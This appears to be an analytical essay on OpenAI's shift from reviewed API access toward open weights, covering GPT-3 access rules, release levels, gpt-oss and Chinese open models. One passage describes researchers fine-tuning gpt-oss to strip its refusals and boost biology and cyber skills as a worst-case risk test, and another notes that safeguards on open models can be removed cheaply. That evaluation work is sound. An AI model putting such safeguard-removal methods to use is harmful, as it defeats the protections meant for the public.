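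The October changelog entry describes a move to an "outcomes-based approach", and the November entry mentions automated and manual monitoring in place of registration. Neither entry gives a reason for the change. OpenAI may have trusted its monitoring more by then, or found that reviews caught too little to justify the delay, but it published no figures on either.

On 30 November 2022, three weeks after ending registration, OpenAI released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot for the general public. OpenAI's staff had told the developer of Raven that this type of product was not allowed. However, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse many harmful requests, and because it ran the service itself, it did not have to rely on an outside developer to monitor conversations. Even so, developers who had given up on a chatbot in 2021 had reason to think the rule was as much about timing and control as about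 the danger of open-ended conversation.

### What needs approval in 2026

OpenAI's policy that took effect on 20 November 2026 requires prior approval for use in national security, intelligence and law enforcement, and for reselling or passing on direct access to its models. A "router", for example, passes on access when it forwards each customer's request to one of several companies' models. Approved intermediaries must match OpenAI's safeguards, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement with OpenAI, according to a Chinese news brief, Eastmoney's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026).

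The approval requirement for intermediaries brings back the old concern about open-ended applications in a narrower form. An ordinary application that uses a model to power its own features needs no approval. A web page that only relays whatever a visitor types might or might not need it.

Some of the old safeguards remain as rules, but developers no longer have to show OpenAI their designs first. For example, developers may not automate high-stakes decisions about medical care, housing or employment without human review, and they may not offer tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

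OpenAI does review applications that developers want to list inside ChatGPT. It began taking submissions in December 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*) and now calls these applications plugins. A plugin gives ChatGPT instructions or connects it to an outside service, such as one that stores the user's notes. Developers must verify their identity, and OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require plugins to be suitable for users as young as 13.

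The process resembles the 2021 review but gives reviewers more information. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, a developer whose plugin connects to an outside service must supply a video, five requests the plugin should handle and three it should not carry out. If the service needs a login, the developer must also provide a test account so reviewers can try their own inputs. In 2021, the form asked only for a video of inputs the developer had chosen.

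After publication, OpenAI scans the connected service every day and lets eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks. It can remove plugins later, although its terms say that it is "not obligated to monitor" them. A company that connects ChatGPT to a private tool for its own staff doesn't have to submit anything, and neither does a developer who uses an OpenAI model to run a recipe assistant on a public website. In March 2021, that developer would have needed a form, a video and OpenAI's permission.

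## The case for an API and the case for open weights

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing its weights, in the FAQ attached to its June 2020 API announcement:

- Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large and costly to run that few organisations besides big companies could have used them. An API would open them to smaller ones.
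- It could respond to misuse more easily. Since it couldn't predict what people would do with the models, it preferred to start with narrow access and broaden it.

Revenue and control over misuse are reasons to withhold the weights, but wider access is not, because OpenAI could have run an API and published the weights too. Other companies could then have rented out the same model.

GPT-3's size was a real obstacle, since its weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and the model has to be split across several processors. The March 2021 post's counts of applications and developers support OpenAI's claim that an API would give many people access, but they don't help much in judging safety.

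### Why OpenAI didn't repeat the GPT-2 release

With GPT-2, OpenAI had tried to limit misuse by releasing the weights in stages. It published four sizes of the model over nine months while it and outside partners studied the risks (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). OpenAI could delay the next release, but it couldn't take back weights it had already published. Other people could also train a similar model. Shevlane's Oxford thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews and reports that open replications overtook OpenAI's efforts within four to seven months of the first release.

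An API let OpenAI withdraw access, and approve one use of a model while refusing another.

The misuse that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 never became obvious. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said it had released the full model after seeing no significant misuse. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it later called its initial decision to hold GPT-2 back "outsized caution". But the lack of obvious misuse is weak evidence that publication did no harm, because OpenAI couldn't see what people did with GPT-2 on their own computers.

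Preventing misuse may not have been the main purpose of the API either. An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron said that it began around January 2020 as an internal tool to let more staff experiment with the company's models. People there only later thought it might be good enough to sell. GPT-3's researchers had published what Cameron called a "really big, dull paper" to avoid attention, but GPT-3 became famous within weeks because early users of the API posted demonstrations online.

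### The argument for publishing the weights

OpenAI's founders once argued for openness. In a 2015 interview that Shevlane quotes, Altman and his co-founder Elon Musk said they wanted AI to be "freely available to everyone". Altman reasoned that if many people had AI systems, there would be the occasional bad actor, but that a single system far more powerful than all the others was the greater danger.

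The Gradient's *OpenAI*, a 2019 essay by the magazine's editor Hugh Zhang, applied a similar argument to GPT-2. Zhang accepted that society should restrict physically destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons. He thought deceptive technologies were different because they lose most of their power once the public knows about them. He gave the example of Photoshop, which lets almost anyone fake a photograph but has done relatively little damage because everybody knows photographs can be faked. He also argued that researchers need published models to check a company's claims and build on its work, and that other laboratories might copy OpenAI's secrecy. He would accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date.

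The Photoshop comparison works best for fake news. Public awareness helps less with spam, which is a problem partly because of its volume. OpenAI later found spam for dubious medical products among the misuse of its API. Awareness doesn't help a distressed person who gets a harmful answer from a chatbot.

Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's leading members, wanted GPT-3's weights made public for the sake of safety, which was also part of OpenAI's reason for wanting an API. He had once made his own version of GPT-2 and decided not to share it. By 2021 he believed that future models could be very dangerous, and that researchers without much money needed to study the inner workings of GPT-3 before those models arrived.

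Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, emphasises the concentration of power. Only a few rich companies have the data and computers to build the largest systems. If they also control access, they decide what the systems are for and whose values the systems reflect. Open weights also free developers from a supplier's rules, such as OpenAI's length limits.

### EleutherAI's models and Microsoft's licence

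EleutherAI released a version of its GPT-Neo model in the same month as OpenAI's post about 300 applications. According to ETCentric, it was about as powerful as the least sophisticated version of GPT-3. Larger models followed, but even the largest was well short of GPT-3's full size:

| EleutherAI release | Parameters | Size of GPT-3 by comparison |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early 2021 | 2.7 billion | 65 times larger |
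| Summer 2021 | 6 billion | 29 times larger |
| February 2022 | 20 billion | 9 times larger |

Releasing the weights did not make the models easy to use. Leahy told Shevlane that people constantly complained that they couldn't run the 2.7-billion-parameter model, and that the hardware for GPT-3 would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He agreed that an API was in some ways more open than released weights. This supports OpenAI's claim about access, at least for 2021.

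Microsoft got more than API access. On 22 September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services. ETCentric described the deal as exclusive and said it gave Microsoft unique access to the model's underlying code. The obvious objection is that OpenAI had refused to give independent researchers the model, then licensed it to one of the world's largest companies, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before.

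OpenAI stated that the deal had "no impact on continued access" to GPT-3 through the API. This addressed customers' fear of losing the service, but not critics' objection to concentrated power. The licence is easier to reconcile with OpenAI's concern about misuse, since a contract can bind one licensee but not the general public.

### Between open and closed

The Microsoft deal also shows that a company can give different people different kinds of access to the same model. Solaiman arranges the options for releasing a model on a scale of six levels:

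| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read what the developer publishes about the model | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged release | Use larger versions as they come out | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's own website or app | ChatGPT |
| API | Connect their own programs to the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model, but without some components, such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
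| Fully open | Download the model, its training data and everything else | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

A developer can make access public or limit it to people it approves. OpenAI limited access to GPT-3 with a waiting list, and a developer can limit downloads by giving the weights only to selected researchers. Limits on downloads are hard to enforce, since one recipient can pass the files on. Stability AI planned to let people try its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the service opened.

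The levels of access between an API and open weights weaken the simplest argument on each side. OpenAI could have let outside researchers examine GPT-3's internals without publishing the weights, so its concern about misuse was not enough to determine how much access those researchers should get. And releasing the weights alone would not have given researchers some of what they wanted, such as the training data.

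### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI's control depended on nobody else publishing an equally good model. The main barrier to doing so was the cost of computing, and Cameron thought this barrier was "tiny" and would last "a year, at best". Another employee, whom Shevlane calls Robin, worried that an open model would undercut rules such as human review, particularly among the least scrupulous developers.

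The lead lasted longer than Cameron expected. When Shevlane was finishing the thesis in February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had released an open model of that size. EleutherAI had relied on computing time donated by Google, which wasn't enough, and by December 2020 it was ready to give up on a full-sized model. It then made a deal with CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company that was moving into cloud computing. EleutherAI would test CoreWeave's hardware and could train a model on it in return, but a global chip shortage delayed the processors.

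The donated computing also drew criticism from Jack Clark, OpenAI's former head of policy. He accused Google of promoting responsible AI while helping to make powerful models public without taking responsibility for their release.

Other companies' choices mattered as much as hardware in limiting access to models like GPT-3. DeepMind, Huawei, and Microsoft with Nvidia all built comparable models and kept them private. Cohere and AI21 Labs sold access through APIs under rules much like OpenAI's. Shevlane found that AI21's terms of use repeatedly linked the company's name to OpenAI's charter, apparently by mistake. OpenAI's restrictions could work without a monopoly as long as everyone who caught up was also cautious. That shared caution ended later in 2022, when Meta released OPT-175B and a community of more than 1,000 researchers called BigScience released BLOOM, which is about GPT-3's size.

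A two-year delay is useful if a company spends it learning about misuse and preparing others for what is coming. But a case for the API that depends on keeping a model from others gets weaker over time.

### What researchers could do through the API

Outside researchers measured GPT-3's bias, tested its mathematics and truthfulness, and worked out better ways of writing prompts, all without the weights. Cameron said that users had got much better computer code out of GPT-3 than OpenAI's own staff had. The API also spared academics from building and running a cluster of processors.

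Few researchers could get free access at first. In September 2020, OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme and was starting with "a very limited number". Those who got access had a quota. One researcher told Shevlane about a student who had to ration experiments on the largest model until the monthly allowance reset. OpenAI was also concerned about costs, since one academic group became its third-biggest customer for a couple of weeks without paying anything.

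A larger quota would not have helped researchers study how the model worked internally. Leahy's group took the signals passing between the layers of one of its own models and trained a classifier on them to detect qualities such as rudeness. The classifier did better on signals from deeper layers, until the last layer, where its performance collapsed. The API returned only GPT-3's final predictions, so nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft could run that experiment on GPT-3. Outsiders also could not alter individual weights to see what changed, or compare versions from different stages of training.

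OpenAI also kept the training data private, so when GPT-3 solved a puzzle, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it had worked out the answer or reproduced it from web text in that data. Shevlane suggests that a company could let researchers search the data without downloading it.

API access also made experiments harder to reproduce. OpenAI said it was "constantly upgrading" its technology, which was good for customers but awkward for a scientist who wanted to repeat an earlier experiment. Anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can rerun a test on exactly the same model.

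The API was therefore good enough for studying what GPT-3 did but poor for studying why it did it. It could have been better than open weights for finding out how people used the model, because OpenAI could see all the traffic. But as Shevlane points out, OpenAI promoted individual applications without publishing an analysis of how customers used GPT-3 overall.

### Who should decide what is acceptable

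Solaiman argues that there is no neutral way to decide what a model may produce. Sexual content is acceptable in some cultures and not in others, and a filter may be unable to distinguish consensual material from abuse. Companies in a few Western countries make these decisions for users all over the world. OpenAI's ban on nearly all sexual content illustrates her concern, because it overrode the rules that AI Dungeon's makers had chosen for their players.

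Shevlane accepts that an API gives a company power but thinks it also makes AI easier for democratic governments to regulate. A government that wants to ban a use can order a few API providers to block it, but with open weights it would have to search the whole market for people running downloaded copies. Open weights can also split responsibility. Under the draft of the EU's AI Act that Shevlane examined, a research group that published a model might have escaped duties concerning its training data because another company had put the model into a product. Shevlane adds that open weights let more people use AI but don't give the public a vote on how others use it.

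This is a strong argument if governments do step in. When they don't, the company makes the rules alone, as OpenAI did in 2021. Cameron was uncomfortable with that and told Shevlane that small companies shouldn't be making such decisions, but that OpenAI had to because there was no decent regulation. Publishing the weights has the opposite drawback, because anyone who downloads the model can set their own rules or have none.

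### OpenAI returns to open weights

By 2024, OpenAI no longer presented the two approaches as alternatives. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for views on models with widely available weights, OpenAI replied that API access and open weights were both "tools for achieving beneficial AI". It acknowledged that open weights had helped academics study models and had let people run models on their own devices and modify them creatively.

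It also gave an example of what an API can do. OpenAI and Microsoft had found state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations. OpenAI argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. That is right, but a hacker who loses an account can switch to another company's open model, so the benefit depends partly on how good those models are.

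OpenAI also said in the comment that before releasing a model's weights, a developer should check how dangerous a malicious person could make the model, since anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and train it further.

OpenAI had to apply that test itself on 5 August 2025, when it released two models called gpt-oss. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that they were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), both models came with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It also reported that the larger one nearly matched OpenAI's closed model o4-mini on core reasoning tests. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release "complementary to our other products", according to VentureBeat.

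*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make the larger model dangerous. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which all but eliminated its refusals without making it less capable. Then they trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

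In OpenAI's own tests, the altered model was weaker overall than o3, which the company offers only as a service. In biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach that threshold either. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model did about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release.

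This test was more demanding than checking whether the published model refused bad requests. It was also fairly conservative, because the researchers did not give rival open models the same malicious training and so probably underestimated their danger. Using rival models as a baseline is a weakness, because if every developer may publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each release looks harmless even though the total increase can be large. The weights also stay in circulation while attackers' training methods improve.

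OpenAI kept selling its leading models the same way after the release. In autumn 2026, it rolled out GPT-6 in ChatGPT and charged by the token for the related GPT-6.1 Sol on its API.

### Chinese open models and copying through an API

By then, US companies had plenty of open models to choose from, many of them Chinese. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses were adopting the Chinese models because they were cheap, customisable and competitive with leading American systems. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and neither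 company had paid a Chinese developer anything.

These companies have much of the independence that advocates of open weights promised. They don't need a supplier's approval for their applications, and running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. But they still partly depend on their suppliers. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system. The committees also found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company can keep running a model it has already downloaded, but it may have to accept worse terms for the next one.

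The security concerns are more serious. The committees cite an American developer's finding in September 2026 that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. The committees add that anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. If the comparison is right, closed access delayed the spread of these capabilities for far less time than it had with GPT-3.

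Even so, the committees want American companies to release more open weights. Their twelve recommendations include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

The committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to copying through APIs. They say federal investigators found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the outputs of American models and replicate their capabilities. OpenAI had counted on quotas to prevent this in 2021, but a copier can get around a per-account limit by opening many accounts that look unrelated.

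OpenAI added a detailed ban on such copying to its usage policies, effective 20 November 2026. Customers may not use OpenAI's models or their outputs to help train a model meant as a substitute for OpenAI's own. The ban covers writing training data, grading another model's answers and choosing which examples it learns from. OpenAI describes the new wording as a clarification of existing restrictions. It says the restrictions are there because training on outputs "can transfer capabilities" without also transferring safeguards.

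That is a significant concession, because OpenAI chose an API partly to keep control of its technology. Withholding the weights prevents customers from copying the model exactly, but they can still use the text it generates to pass on some of its abilities. OpenAI can close the account of anyone it catches doing this, but they keep the text they have already collected.
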